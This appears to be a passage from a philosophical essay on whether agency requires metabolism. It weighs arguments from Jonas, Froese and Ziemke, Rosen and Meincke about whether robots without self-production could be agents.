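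Stapleton and Froese make the strongest general statement of the group, but even they say that what matters in a self-producing system is how its metabolic processes are organised, not which materials carry them out. If so, "biologically embodied" may include systems that no biologist would recognise as biological.

### Who draws the boundary

An engineer who builds a mobile robot decides where the robot's boundary lies. Stapleton and Froese point out that she could equally treat a swarm of robots as the system, or one robot together with its surroundings, depending on what she wants to explain. A cell's boundary depends less on the observer, because the cell makes its own membrane.

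The biologist Jakob von Uexküll similarly compared a watch with a newt. A watchmaker makes the hands, springs and cogs and then fits them together, whereas a newt begins as a single cell and its organs grow out of what is already there. Jonas turned this kind of contrast into a claim about identity, and reserved the word "individuals" for things "whose being is their own doing". An organism constantly replaces its matter, so it is not identical with any particular batch of it, but it dies if it stops getting new matter. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom". Froese and Ziemke think that current robots have nothing like it, because a robot's identity consists in the present arrangement of its parts, which somebody else put there.

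A robot's boundary does not depend only on how its maker sees it, because pushing the chassis moves the whole robot whether or not anyone is watching. The same is true of a stone. Current robots are separate objects, but they do not make themselves into separate objects. This difference bears on whether they are agents only given premise 2, which ties having norms to having made oneself. The contrast also requires metabolism in the third sense, because a battery powers a chassis without building it.

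Stapleton and Froese think an artificial system could meet the condition of individuality if the processes that constitute it held it together and so distinguished it from its environment. The argument from boundaries therefore supports the modest conclusion well but gives very little support to the strong one.

### Whose goals the robot serves

Engineers in the 1940s had proposed that purpose was a matter of feedback, which a torpedo uses to steer towards its target. Jonas took up the torpedo example and objected that sensing and moving are not enough for purpose. He argued that the purpose must also belong to something, a centre of "concern" between the sensors and the motors.

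Paul Bourgine and John Stewart imagined a robot that moves about on a table and must neither stay still nor fall off the edge. They counted it as cognitive as long as it used its sensations to trigger actions that met these two conditions. Froese and Ziemke add a third condition, for example that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. The robot now stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle, although which side it is on matters only to the experimenter.

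Giving the robot an inner signal for its needs doesn't obviously help. Domenico Parisi gave a robot two such signals, one for hunger and one for thirst. They affected what the robot did, but Froese and Ziemke regard the names "hunger" and "thirst" as the designer's interpretation. Without those names, the robot just has a more complicated path from sensors to motors. *A Matter of Time* (2026) extends the point from thermostats to hammers and engines, whose functions come from users or designers.

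Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, raise the same problem by asking whether an AI system or its creator decides if the system's action has succeeded. They consider this question a serious obstacle to calling the system an agent. The question is fair, but people also constantly evaluate one another's actions without depriving anyone of agency.

The weakest version of this argument is that a robot's goals are not its own because an engineer gave them to it. This does not follow, since a child gets many of her goals from her parents and her appetite from natural selection, and they are still hers. Barandiaran and Moreno use a better test, which is whether the system could exist without reaching the goal state.

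Under this test, the argument again depends entirely on premise 2, and whether the system was designed no longer matters. If an engineer made a system that had to reach certain states to exist, its norms would count as its own. The test also shows why metabolism in the second sense is not enough. The charging robot has its own energy supply, and a low battery threatens its behaviour. But a flat battery does not threaten its existence, so on this view keeping the battery charged is still a goal that somebody else set.

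### Doing and being in one process

A technician can replace a robot's controller without changing its motors, but it is much harder to separate what a bacterium does from what keeps it in existence. Moreno and Etxeberria argue that in the simplest organisms, self-construction and activity in the environment are two aspects of one organisation, distinguishable only conceptually. Sensing and moving are themselves metabolic, because they work by the same kinds of material change as internal processes such as energy conversion. A robot exists before it acts, but on their view a bacterium's existence and activity have no such order.

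This may overstate how unified even bacteria are. Barandiaran and Moreno observe that *E. coli* steers using chemical pathways that take no direct part in building the cell. These pathways therefore have the partial independence that Barandiaran and Moreno require of any regulatory part. The cell still makes the pathways' molecules, so behaviour depends on metabolism even where the two are distinct.

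In larger animals the separation goes much further. Moreno and Etxeberria link this to the growth in size of organisms that depend on movement. Barandiaran and Moreno explain that signals that spread by diffusion are too slow to coordinate a large body. Adding more chemical signals to control movement would also begin to interfere with the chemistry that keeps the organism alive. The single-celled *Paramecium* partly avoids these limits by using electrical changes across its surface to coordinate its many cilia, the hair-like structures it swims with. But these changes spread evenly in all directions, which restricts what they can control. Neurons, which began to form networks about 600 million years ago, carry signals quickly along particular routes.

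Barandiaran and Moreno call the nervous system "hierarchically decoupled" from metabolism. It is hierarchical because metabolism builds, repairs and powers the neurons, and decoupled because the state of metabolism does not fix what they do from moment to moment. The chemistry of digestion, or even a neuron's own metabolism, is of little use in predicting that neuron's activity. The electrical activity of other neurons and what the animal is sensing and doing are better predictors. Nerves act on muscles in a similar way. The pattern of nerve impulses triggers the muscle to contract using its own energy, much as a signal between two computers has its effect through its pattern and not its power.

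The decoupling is local, and the animal's behaviour must still meet its metabolic needs in the long run. Hunger and pain are among the signals that keep behaviour and metabolism connected. An animal whose nervous system ignored these signals for long would starve or bleed to death, and its nervous system would die too.

Both sides can use the comparison between a robot's controller and a nervous system. Each is insulated from the construction of the body, and Barandiaran and Moreno say that this insulation lets roboticists study behaviour in its own right. They also concede that, from the point of view of sensing and moving, an animal's biological needs are an outside source of the limits it must respect. External limits alone therefore cannot disqualify the robot's controller. The difference must be that the animal's limits come from the rest of the same self-producing organism, while the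 robot's come from people.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nasuto and others grew rat neurons on an array of electrodes and let them control a small mobile robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back motor commands, but the system showed no evidence of agency of its own. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that it lacked the metabolic organisation of a whole animal. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, since a small culture of neurons differs from a rat in many other ways. But it helps make premise 3 more precise. Each neuron metabolised in the third sense, so the premise must be about the metabolism of the system that acts, not just some of its parts.

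For a single cell, the unity of doing and being requires metabolism in the third sense throughout. For an animal, that unity requires this metabolism to build the nervous system and a supply of energy to run it. A robot has only the energy supply. This describes well how animals came to have behaviour. But a nervous system's dependence on metabolism does not show that every controller must depend on it, and Barandiaran and Moreno do not claim that it does. They think the lack of biological embodiment "severely limits" the attribution of agency to existing robots. They suggest another research programme, in which engineers would build agents that maintain the organisation of their own behaviour.

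### What a switched-off robot loses

If someone switches the robot off for a month, it will be the same robot when she switches it on again. Jonas wrote that a feedback mechanism "may be going, or may be at rest", and that it exists in either state. An organism has to keep going, because its existence consists in its activity. Froese and Ziemke call the organism's way of existing "being by doing" and the robot's "being by being". A system whose parts last whether or not it does anything has nothing to gain or lose by acting. This is the argument from precariousness, and it is probably the main reason anyone would accept premise 2.

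Taken literally, Jonas's claim has exceptions. In Boden's example, a frozen spore has stopped all its chemistry but is not necessarily dead. A defender of the claim can reply that the cold is preserving the spore, and that at ordinary temperatures it would fall apart without repair. On this view, a system is precarious if it would fall apart without repair under the conditions in which it normally lives.

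Robots also decay, since bearings wear and metal rusts. But a robot's activity is one of the main causes of its wear, whereas a cell's activity replaces what has worn out. Some parts of ordinary machines also need constant activity to last. The charge that stores each bit in a computer's working memory soon leaks away, so the memory circuits have to keep rewriting it. The stored pattern is precarious in a small way, but the circuits that rewrite it are not, and the pattern does nothing to rebuild them. A machine's parts must therefore not only be fragile but also maintain one another, as a cell's parts do.

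The argument requires metabolism in the third sense or something else that rebuilds a system's parts. Dependence on energy is not enough, because the robot in the cupboard needs none to go on existing. *A Matter of Time* likewise argues that neither persistence nor a flow of energy is enough for agency, which needs an organisation that produces the constraints through which it continues to act.

The hardest step in the argument is from precariousness to concern. Jonas thought that when something stays in existence by constantly renewing itself, people are right to attribute to it a minimal concern to go on existing. But self-maintenance alone does not show that a cell cares about anything. Froese and Ziemke claim that a meaningful perspective has its basis in metabolism, but they admit in a footnote that this does not follow by logical necessity. They write that readers should judge the claim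 by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

If the link between precariousness and concern is a hypothesis justified by its role in a theory, it cannot rule out other sources of concern in advance, as the strong conclusion requires. Premise 2 needs only the weaker claim that precariousness gives a system a standard of success and failure, which is easier to defend.

Froese and Ziemke do not want to rule out artificial agents. They say fully metabolising artificial agents are impractical and perhaps impossible to design, but they set aside the question of whether metabolism is the only way of "being by doing". Much of their article sets out principles for designing AI systems that generate their own identity, a task they call the "hard problem" of their approach. They think engineers could not assemble such a system from outside like an ordinary robot, and would have to create conditions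 in which it formed itself. They also claim only that self-production and adaptivity are necessary for intentional agency, so a robot that had both might still lack something such agency requires.

### Organisms come from organisms

Soto and Sonnenschein add a historical argument. Flames and other self-organising physical systems appear spontaneously when the conditions are right, and a physicist can study one without knowing its past. An organism exists only because an earlier organism reproduced, whereas a robot has makers and perhaps earlier models but no ancestors. Each organism also has its own history from conception to death and belongs to a lineage that could have evolved very differently.

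This is true, but it is unclear why agency should require descent from other organisms. The first cells cannot have descended from other cells. If they were agents, agency does not require such descent, and if they were not, defenders of the argument have to explain how later cells became agents. A chemist might also assemble a bacterium from bottled ingredients that swam towards sugar and rebuilt itself exactly as *E. coli* does. Its lack of a parent would be an odd reason to deny that it was acting. This bacterium would metabolise in all three of Boden's senses and still lack the required descent, so the argument does not depend on metabolism in any of them.

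Soto and Sonnenschein's second argument, which concerns materials, supports premise 3 more directly. A hammer can be steel or brass so long as it drives nails, but they hold that the functions of organisms are inseparable from the materials organisms are made of, such as DNA, proteins and membranes. This suggests, in their view, that agency is inseparable from those materials too. Biologists have good reason to insist that a cell is not software running on interchangeable hardware, but it does not follow that only these materials could perform an organism's functions. Boden allowed for an unfamiliar biochemistry, and Stapleton and Froese put the organisation of a system before its materials. Soto and Sonnenschein themselves explain the mutual dependence of organs by closure of constraints, which is defined without reference to any particular substance.

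They think only cells can express minimal agency, which excludes viruses and even ecosystems. They are more cautious about machines than these arguments might suggest, saying only that it is "unlikely" that any could develop agency of its own. They recommend regulating AI whether or not it ever does.

### The argument from computation

Another argument against artificial agents concerns algorithms, meaning procedures that a computer carries out by following explicit rules. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even inside a robot. He gives three differences between organisms and algorithms:

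- Organisms manufacture themselves and so can set their own goals, while an algorithm's goals and its computing environment come from somebody else.
- In an organism the code and the physical machinery are closely integrated, while computer engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can.
- Organisms live in a "large world" of ambiguous and badly defined problems, while an algorithm exists in a "small world" where everything is already well defined.

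The difference in self-manufacture repeats the argument from metabolism, taken in the third sense. The difference in integration concerns how computers work, and the difference between large and small worlds concerns which problems an algorithm can handle. A system might handle ambiguous problems very well and still have no goals of its own, so its success or failure at them would not show whether Jaeger's view of agency is correct.

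Jaeger applies his view to large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text. Their designers don't write out each goal in detail, but he says that people still set the models' task, such as finding patterns in language to complete phrases. He rates the chance of such a model ever achieving real agency as "almost infinitesimally small". He does not rule out artificial agency, but says it would require conceptual breakthroughs as well as new materials and computer architectures. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

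The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen offered a more formal reason for thinking that algorithms cannot capture life. He used Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever brings about a change, as distinct from the material that changes. An enzyme is an efficient cause of a reaction, and the sugar it breaks down is the material. As *A Matter of Time* explains, a system is closed to efficient causation when the efficient causes it requires are produced or maintained by transformations within the same organisation. It can still take in food. Rosen represented such a system by three mappings:

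f: A → B

Φ: B → H(A, B)

β: H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B))

Here A is the set of materials that the cell takes in, B is the set of its products, and H(A, B) is a set of possible mappings from A to B. Metabolism, f, turns materials into products. Repair, Φ, uses products to restore f. Replication, β, uses f to restore Φ. Something must then restore β, which seems to start an endless series. Rosen showed that, under certain mathematical conditions, one of the products in B can serve as β. The system can then make all of its own efficient causes.

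Rosen held that no mechanism or algorithm has this organisation. Bishop and Nasuto rely on later work by his student Aloisius Louie, which treats closure as all or nothing. They infer that nobody can reach closure by adding components to a machine, just as a chain of short straight lines can get ever closer to a curve without being curved. They also argue that computation depends on an observer's interpretation. For example, an electronic gate might output 5 volts only when both its inputs are 5 volts. This gate computes "and" if 5 volts stands for "true", but "or" if 0 volts does.

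The inference from Rosen's mathematics to machines is less secure than Bishop and Nasuto suggest. They describe a mechanism as a system whose organisation comes from outside, which makes it close to true by definition that no mechanism is closed. It doesn't follow that engineers couldn't build something that was closed. An all-or-nothing property can still be attainable, since the first living things must have acquired it somehow. The claim about algorithms is also in dispute. In 2009 Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed closure to efficient causation in the lambda calculus, a standard formal language for computation, and concluded that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating it.

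Bishop and Nasuto are writing mainly about consciousness. They deny that computation alone could produce it, and they say that "tin-can" robots, whose parts are made and assembled by engineers, have no metabolic stake in what happens to them. But they leave open whether an artificial system with the right physical organisation could be conscious, and they mention systems "functionally equivalent to metabolically active systems" as candidates.

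The argument from computation and the argument from metabolism exclude different things from agency. Grey Walter's tortoises ran on a few valves and motors and followed no program, so an argument about algorithms does not apply to them. The argument from metabolism does exclude them, because they did not build or maintain their bodies. If someone found an algorithm that reproduced every chemical change in a bacterium, Rosen would be wrong about algorithms, but the bacterium would still make its own membrane out of sugar, and the case for its agency would be as good as before.

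## The objection that known agency does not settle what is possible

Every agent that both sides of this dispute recognise is alive, so it is natural to suspect that agency requires metabolism. Anne Sophie Meincke thinks that some defenders of bio-agency have treated this suspicion as an established result. She calls the recent steps towards a biologically grounded concept of agency promising, and she values the criticism of embodied robotics for bringing out important differences between organisms and existing robots. But she finds the criticism "too strong" when it becomes a claim that robots, for fundamental reasons, cannot be agents. That claim depends on an inference from "agency-as-we-know-it" to "agency-as-it-could-be", which she argues has no empirical or conceptual justification.

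Her wording echoes Christopher Langton, one of the founders of artificial life, who wanted biologists to study "life-as-it-could-be" as well as the life they knew. The objection is compatible with the modest conclusion that no existing robot is an agent. Meincke also needs only to show that the arguments against an agent without metabolism fail, not to produce such an agent.

Meincke might fill in the details differently, but a natural reconstruction of the empirical half of her objection begins with common descent.

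### One history of life

Biologists have very good evidence that all known organisms share an ancestor. Bacteria, oaks and people all store hereditary information in DNA, read it with nearly the same genetic code and make their proteins on ribosomes. Even a study of a thousand species therefore covers only one history of life. Such a study can show what known agents have in common, but it is much weaker evidence of what any agent must have, because the species may share a feature only through inheritance.

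Amino acids come in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed. Every known organism that acts metabolises, but every one also builds its proteins almost entirely from the left-handed form. Nobody concludes that a creature with right-handed proteins would be unable to act. An argument that agency requires metabolism therefore needs a reason beyond this correlation to treat metabolism differently from handedness.

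Bayes' theorem shows how much the correlation is worth. Let N be the hypothesis that agency requires metabolism in the third sense, C the hypothesis that it does not, and E the observation that every agent found so far metabolises in that sense. Then:

P(N | E) / P(C | E) = [P(E | N) / P(E | C)] × [P(N) / P(C)]

If N is true, E is certain, so how strongly E supports N depends on how likely E would be if metabolism were not required. If E would still be 90 per cent likely, someone who began with even odds on N should now give it a probability of only about 53 per cent. If E would be only 10 per cent likely, the same person should give N a probability of about 91 per cent.

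The higher figure for E seems closer to the truth. Before there were engineers, only natural selection could produce anything as complicated as an agent, and it works on things that reproduce. To reproduce, a thing must collect matter and energy and turn them into another body, or use the machinery of something that can, as a virus does. Many proteins in a cell also last only hours or days, so a cell that did not rebuild itself would not survive long enough to do much. A steel robot that somebody else had to assemble could never have evolved, whether or not it would have been an agent. Metabolism may therefore be necessary for agents to arise without help, rather than for agency itself. Engineers have been building mobile robots for less than a century, so the lack of an agreed exception is weak evidence too.

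E may not even be an observation. Someone who thinks the charging robot is a simple agent will deny that every known agent metabolises. The defender replies that the robot's goals are not its own. That may be right, but it relies on a theory of where goals come from. The sample looks uniform only if we use that theory to decide which cases belong in it, so its uniformity isn't independent evidence for the theory.

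### What birds could show about flight

Suppose that naturalists knew of flight only from birds. They could learn how feathers and flapping keep a bird in the air, and confirm it by trimming some feathers. They would still have no good reason to conclude that flight requires feathers, and bats fly without them. Flight doesn't require flapping either. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley realised that a flapping wing both holds the bird up and drives it forward, and he sketched a machine with fixed wings for lift and separate paddles for propulsion. Aeroplanes later showed that the two functions can be separated.

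Aeroplanes, like birds and anything else heavier than air, have to push air downwards to stay up in still air. This follows from the laws of mechanics, so naturalists could be confident of it however few kinds of flyer they had seen. A sample from a single lineage can therefore support a universal limit if a more general theory explains why the limit holds.

Physics explains part of the link between agency and metabolism. Anything that moves or regulates itself does physical work, which takes energy, so every physical agent must metabolise in Boden's first sense. No comparable law requires a system that uses energy for behaviour to use it for building a body as well. How much rebuilding a system needs depends on how fast its parts decay and how long it has to last, and a steel chassis decays far more slowly than an enzyme.

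An important weakness of the comparison with flight is that anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground, whereas the two sides here disagree about what would count as a robot being an agent. A defender of bio-agency can say that the charging robot only looks like an agent, much as a model aeroplane on a string only looks as if it flies. Aeroplanes show that an inference from one lineage can go badly wrong, but they don't show that the inference from known agents to all possible agents is wrong.

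Few defenders of the metabolic requirement rely on counting cases. Jonas, and Froese and Ziemke, argue from precariousness. If their theory is correct, it explains why agency requires metabolism, as mechanics explains why flight requires pushing air downwards. The empirical half of the objection therefore defeats only arguments that rest solely on the organisms we know. Against the others, it shows that the strong conclusion depends entirely on the theory that norms come from precariousness, which Froese and Ziemke themselves don't present as a necessary truth.

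### Whether "agent" already means something that metabolises

If metabolism were part of the meaning of "agent", as being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor", the narrowness of the sample would not matter. A robot without metabolism would be ruled out by definition, with no need to survey known agents.

The everyday concept of agency does not seem to require metabolism. People talked about agents long before nineteenth-century physiologists worked out the idea of metabolism. Medieval theologians argued in detail about what angels could do, and took them to act without bodies. Their readers understood them, even though there may be no angels and perhaps nothing without a body could act. A sceptic who wanted to prove the theologians wrong needed an argument, because the definition of "agent" did not rule out what they said.

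Some theorists make life part of the definition of agency. Virenque and Mossio (2023), in *What is Agency?*, define it as a capacity of autonomous living beings, roughly organisms, to control their interactions with the environment and adjust their own organisation so as to maintain their existence. By this definition, a robot that is not alive is not an agent. As Fulda stresses, biological agency is a theoretical construct and not an analysis of the ordinary notion, so biologists can define it to suit their work. But a definition chosen for biology can't show that a robot could never do anything by itself for goals of its own, a question that can be asked without using the word "agent".

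Other biologists, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), write in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* that "there is no life without agency", a claim that is easy to confuse with this definition. If they are right, every living thing is an agent, but it does not follow that every agent is a living thing.

### Definitions that leave metabolism out

A 2023 John Templeton Foundation report on biological agency acknowledges that the term has no agreed definition. This makes it hard to maintain that metabolism is part of the meaning of "agent", unless every definition that omits it is defective. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of an agent used in different fields, none of which mentions metabolism.

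| Concept | What it requires | The robot that drives to its charger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent | Behaviour whose immediate cause is inside the system | Qualifies |
| Intelligent agent, from AI | Sensing the environment and changing behaviour in response | Qualifies |
| Rational agent, from economics | Choices consistent enough to describe as maximising some quantity | Qualifies if its choices are consistent |
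| Intentional agent, from philosophy of mind | Beliefs, desires and intentions that cause behaviour in the right way | Disputed |

The minimal concept comes from Fred Dretske's distinction between what a thing does and what happens to it. A rat does something when it moves its paw towards a lever, but not when a scientist moves the paw. The robot's own controller and motors turn its wheels, so it is an agent in this sense. The economists' concept is only slightly harder for the robot to meet. If it chooses charging over exploring, and exploring over standing still, it must also choose charging over standing still. An engineer could guarantee this in a few lines of code. The intentional concept may exclude the robot, but it also excludes the bacterium, so it doesn't support bio-agency.

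Okasha does not think that any of the four concepts captures what makes organisms distinctive. He considers the concept from AI the closest to what people mean when they say that organisms really are agents, but thermostats satisfy it, and so do single organs and cells within a body. He suspects that autonomy is missing. Defenders of bio-agency can therefore accept all four concepts and say that they have a fifth in mind. This is a fair reply, but it gives up the claim that metabolism is part of what "agent" means in general. The defenders must then show that the fifth concept requires metabolism. The obvious candidate for what this concept adds is that an agent's goals or control must be its own.

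Much depends on what "own" means. Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea treat agency as internal control. If control is internal whenever the controller is located inside the system, the charging robot has it and a remote-controlled car does not. If the system must also have produced the controller, the robot lacks internal control, as does every other machine that engineers assemble. The second reading makes self-production a requirement again, but it needs an argument, since the word "internal" fits both readings.

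### Agency as a pattern of behaviour

Fulda's comparison of constitutive and dynamical accounts raises the same question in a more developed form. A constitutive account describes the organisation that makes something an agent, which for Moreno and Mossio is closure of constraints. A dynamical account, such as the philosopher Denis Walsh's, describes what an agent would do in different circumstances. On this account, an agent is persistent, because it keeps pursuing its goal when disturbed, and plastic, because it can change course to reach that goal.

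Fulda's example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if it had run straight on, so would the cheetah. Suppose that a system S does φ in order to achieve ψ in circumstances C. Two further claims should then normally be true:

- If achieving ψ had required φ* instead of φ, S would have done φ*.
- If S had had a different goal, ψ*, which required φ*, S would have done φ*.

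An experimenter can test this by changing the circumstances while the goal stays the same. An amoeba hunting smaller single-celled creatures passes, although it has no legs, eyes or brain. So does a reasonably good charging robot, which takes another route if someone moves the charger or puts a chair in the way. Judged by its dynamics, the robot has a goal, whether or not it metabolises.

Fulda nevertheless denies that such machines are agents. He counts guided missiles and thermostats as purposive systems, but says that their goals are derivative because designers have determined them, whereas agents determine their own. This distinction separates machines from organisms today, but it could place a robot without metabolism alongside organisms if the robot acquired goals that nobody had given it. Fulda's definition, unlike Virenque and Mossio's, does not rule this out in advance.

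Fulda's own proposal combines the two kinds of account. In his view, a pattern of dealing with an environment defines agency, and closure of constraints explains how organisms physically produce that pattern. He suggests that biological agency is a "universality class", a term from physics for systems that behave alike in some respect although they are made of quite different things. A fluid near its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, obeys the same mathematical laws as certain magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. A physicist who had studied only fluids would therefore be wrong to say that critical behaviour needs molecules that can flow. Fulda's subject is organisms, so bringing robots into the class would take a further argument. But if agency is this sort of property, we should not expect all agents to have the same underlying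 constitution.

### Anticipation and self-production

In June 2026, Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson proposed a theory that may seem to drop self-production altogether, because it defines agency in terms of anticipation. In *A Matter of Time*, they say that a goal-directed organisation becomes an agent when it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures, and when this anticipation comes from within. A robot that left for its charger early because it predicted a steep climb on the way would be doing something like this.

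López-Díaz and Gershenson require anticipation to come from within a system that produces itself, so an ordinary robot fails their conditions however well it predicts. But they call these conditions "defeasible", meaning open to exceptions, and they describe the path from self-production to agency as the biological route. They also doubt that purposes grounded in a system's own organisation are enough alone to separate every organism from every possible machine.

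Their method bears more directly on Meincke's objection than their definition does. They start with a diagram of an organisation that makes and assembles all its own working parts, delete particular relations from it, and compare what the weaker organisations could still do. The diagram lets them separate self-repair, regulation and anticipation, which occur together in living cells, where removing one usually damages the others. The method replaces a general worry about unknown kinds of agent with specific candidates that someone could try to build, though it does not prove that any of them could exist.

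### Agents that are not alive as wholes

In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Barbara Tomczyk (2024) looks for exceptions among existing systems. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's three conditions for agency do not require an agent to be alive, and Tomczyk applies them to people working with tools and to groups.

One of her examples is someone who uses a sensory substitution device, such as one that turns camera images into patterns of touch. The device changes what the person does, and the person changes what the device detects, so continuously that it makes sense to treat the two as one system pursuing one goal. Groups also have norms that nobody outside imposes on them. Even people in a queue behave in ways that none of them could have brought about alone. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further, arguing that a social system consists of communications, not people. Each communication leads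 to others, so on his view the system produces its own components without any chemistry of its own.

The theorist John Mingers objects that groups do not produce their members, who can leave and can belong to several groups at once. He also thinks Luhmann never explains how communications arise from the people who communicate. Tomczyk takes this seriously and accepts that living people are responsible for meeting the conditions of normativity and asymmetry in all her cases.

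Her examples therefore support only a limited conclusion. If a committee can be an agent, an agent need not metabolise as a whole, and the strong conclusion is false in its simplest form. A defender can still claim that every agent either metabolises or has parts that do. That would exclude a robot of metal and plastic but admit some combinations of people and machines. Tomczyk thinks that agency could arise from processes other than those of life, and that a future artificial agent might function just like an organism without being biologically alive. Committees don't show this, because all their members are living things that metabolise.

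Letting observers choose where a system ends, as Tomczyk partly does, also creates a problem. She discusses Fred Cummins's suggestion that a cat and the kitten she is warming could count as a single agent, in which case the kitten's movement comes from inside the system. By the same reasoning, a robot and the technicians who repair it could count as a self-maintaining whole. But then the agent would be the robot and technicians together, and whether the robot alone is an agent would remain an open question.

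### Water and H2O

The conceptual half of the objection assumes that if metabolism is essential to agency, competent speakers should be able to find it in the concept. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave a reason to doubt this in the 1970s. People used the word "water" long before chemists discovered that water is H2O. If Kripke and Putnam are right, nothing could be water without being H2O, although nobody could have learned this by reflecting on the word. Putnam argued that a liquid on a distant planet that looked, tasted and quenched thirst like water, but had a different chemical composition, would not be water.

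A defender of bio-agency can use this model to argue that "agent" refers to whatever kind of thing bacteria, cats and people are, and that biologists have discovered that things of this kind metabolise. A robot that behaved exactly like a cat would then be like fool's gold. This is probably the best reply to the conceptual half of the objection, because it explains how metabolism could be essential to agency even though we can easily imagine angels and robots acting.

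The inference from known agents to all possible agents works only if "agent" behaves like "water", whose meaning depends on what known samples are made of. Many words don't work this way. Something counts as a clock because it tells the time, even if it lacks the weights and gears of the first clocks. Even names for natural materials can cover more than one thing. Mineralogists discovered in the nineteenth century that jade was two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people went on calling both jade. If "agent" is more like "clock" or "jade", the discovery that known agents metabolise would not show that all agents must.

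The model also leaves open which discovery the biologists have made. Bacteria and cats share metabolism, but they also share closure of constraints, adaptive regulation, carbon chemistry and left-handed proteins. Chemists could identify the essence of water because they could split it into hydrogen and oxygen, recombine them and explain how the result behaved. Nobody has similarly separated metabolism from regulation to see which of them agency goes with. If Barandiaran and Moreno are right that *Buchnera* is alive but not an agent, metabolism cannot be the whole essence of agency, though it might still be an essential part, as hydrogen is of water.

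Fulda connects this disagreement with two views of what it takes to fit a property into the natural world. The first, which he calls scientific essentialism and finds behind the organisational account of agency, requires us to identify what constitutes the property. The second, scientific emergentism, requires less, and he thinks it suits a property defined by its dynamics. The comparison with water assumes that agency belongs with the essentialist cases. Defenders of the strong conclusion may be able to argue for this, but they can't assume it, because it is close to what they set out to prove.

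### Organisms as processes

Meincke's own view of what is essential to organisms gives metabolism a central place. *Autopoiesis, Biological Autonomy and the Process View of Life* (Meincke 2018) argues that organisms are processes, not things. Philosophers have traditionally thought of a thing, or "substance", as having an identity that comes before any change it undergoes. On Meincke's view, an organism has no such unchanging core. She contrasts it with a network of pipes, in which water flows through a fixed structure that it did not make. In an organism, the flow of matter and energy also rebuilds the structure. On this view, as on Jonas's, an organism that stops metabolising ceases to exist.

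Meincke extends this to the constraints in Montévil and Mossio's theory. On her view, the blood vessels and enzymes that channel processes are themselves slower processes, though they seem to be stable things. She also adopts the claim that an organism's adaptive dealings with its environment get their functions from metabolic self-production. So she does not underestimate metabolism. She can hold that it is essential to organisms, and that it explains why they act, without holding that it is essential to agents.

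According to process ontology, things are themselves stabilised processes, so a robot belongs to the same category of being as an organism. The process view therefore does not really support the argument that robots cannot be agents because a robot is a thing and only a process can make itself. A robot differs from an organism in how it stays stable, since it relies on strong materials and a technician. This difference is large and fits what Meincke grants about existing robots, but it isn't obvious that engineers could never reduce it.

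The theory of autopoiesis allows self-production in more than one chemistry. Meincke emphasises that Maturana and Varela took the organisation of living systems to be the same whatever their components are. If this organisation is the hidden essence that the comparison with water requires, a machine made of unfamiliar materials could have it, though the machine would still have to produce its own components.

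In a later work, *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness*, Meincke (2023) starts from Aristotle's idea that living things move themselves, whereas lifeless things are only moved. She concludes that life is by its nature experiential, and that this experience is rooted in the intrinsic purposiveness of living things. An argument from experience would exclude lifeless robots from agency if agency required experience and only living things could have it. The claim that all life involves experience supports neither premise, because it is consistent with agents that have purposes without experience and with experience outside life.

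### Biology as a guide

Moreno agrees with Meincke that known agents and possible agents are different subjects. He distinguishes the simplest agent "as-we-know-it", which is the simplest anybody has found, from the simplest agent "as-it-should-be", which is the simplest that could exist, whether in a laboratory or in some other origin of life. He calls the search for the second more radical because its object is the organisation and materials that agency requires, rather than how organisms happen to provide them. He argues that researchers ultimately have to study how biology produced agents, though he allows that building candidates and seeing what works may look like the better strategy. He thinks they need to study biology to make sense of paradoxical cases of minimal agents, and that they will learn fundamental lessons from it for making artificial ones.

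This is good advice, partly because imagination is a poor guide to possibility. We can easily picture a robot with its own goals if we picture only its behaviour. But agency may also require much else that organisms have, such as a partly independent means of regulation. Philosophers who say that a non-metabolising agent is obviously possible have usually not explained how it would achieve any of this.

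However, advice about where to look does not limit what there is to find. Cayley learned from birds by working out which of their features did which job, and then he left out flapping. Researchers who use organisms in the same way will have to ask what metabolism does for agency and whether anything else could do it. Studying organisms can answer only part of that question. *Buchnera* may be a natural case of metabolism without agency, but natural selection could hardly have produced agency without metabolism, for the same reason that it could not have produced a steel robot. Anyone looking for such a case will have to look at what people can make.

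### Who has to prove what

Defenders of the strong conclusion may argue that anyone who believes agency can have another basis should have to identify it. They have explained how organisms come to have norms, and their critics have offered no comparable explanation for machines.

This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to call an agent now. Nobody has to believe that the charging robot has goals of its own until somebody gives a good reason to think so. But the rule does not settle what is possible. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because such machines would violate laws with enormous independent support, not merely because inventors have failed to build one. The strong conclusion likewise makes a claim about every possible robot, so it needs the same kind of support.

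Failure to build an artificial agent would be weak evidence at best that such agents are impossible. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. Such cells exist, so engineers can fail to build even a kind of agent that is known to be possible.

Anyone who goes beyond Meincke's objection and asserts that agents without metabolism are possible does take on a burden of proof. Showing that the idea involves no contradiction is not enough. They would have to describe a system that does not build its own body but for which things can still go well or badly, and explain why the standard for going well or badly belongs to the system and not to its makers. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde have at least named a candidate, patterns of perceiving and moving that sustain themselves as habits do.

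## What observations of organisms show about metabolism and behaviour

Organisms cannot provide an example of agency without metabolism, but they can show how closely the two are connected. Metabolism might only build an organism's body and power its movements, or it might also direct those movements, so that the organism changes course because its energy is running low. Barandiaran and his colleagues were thinking of bacteria whose metabolism directs their movements when they used swimming towards sugar as an example of minimal agency. Biologists have been testing whether real bacteria work this way since the 1960s.

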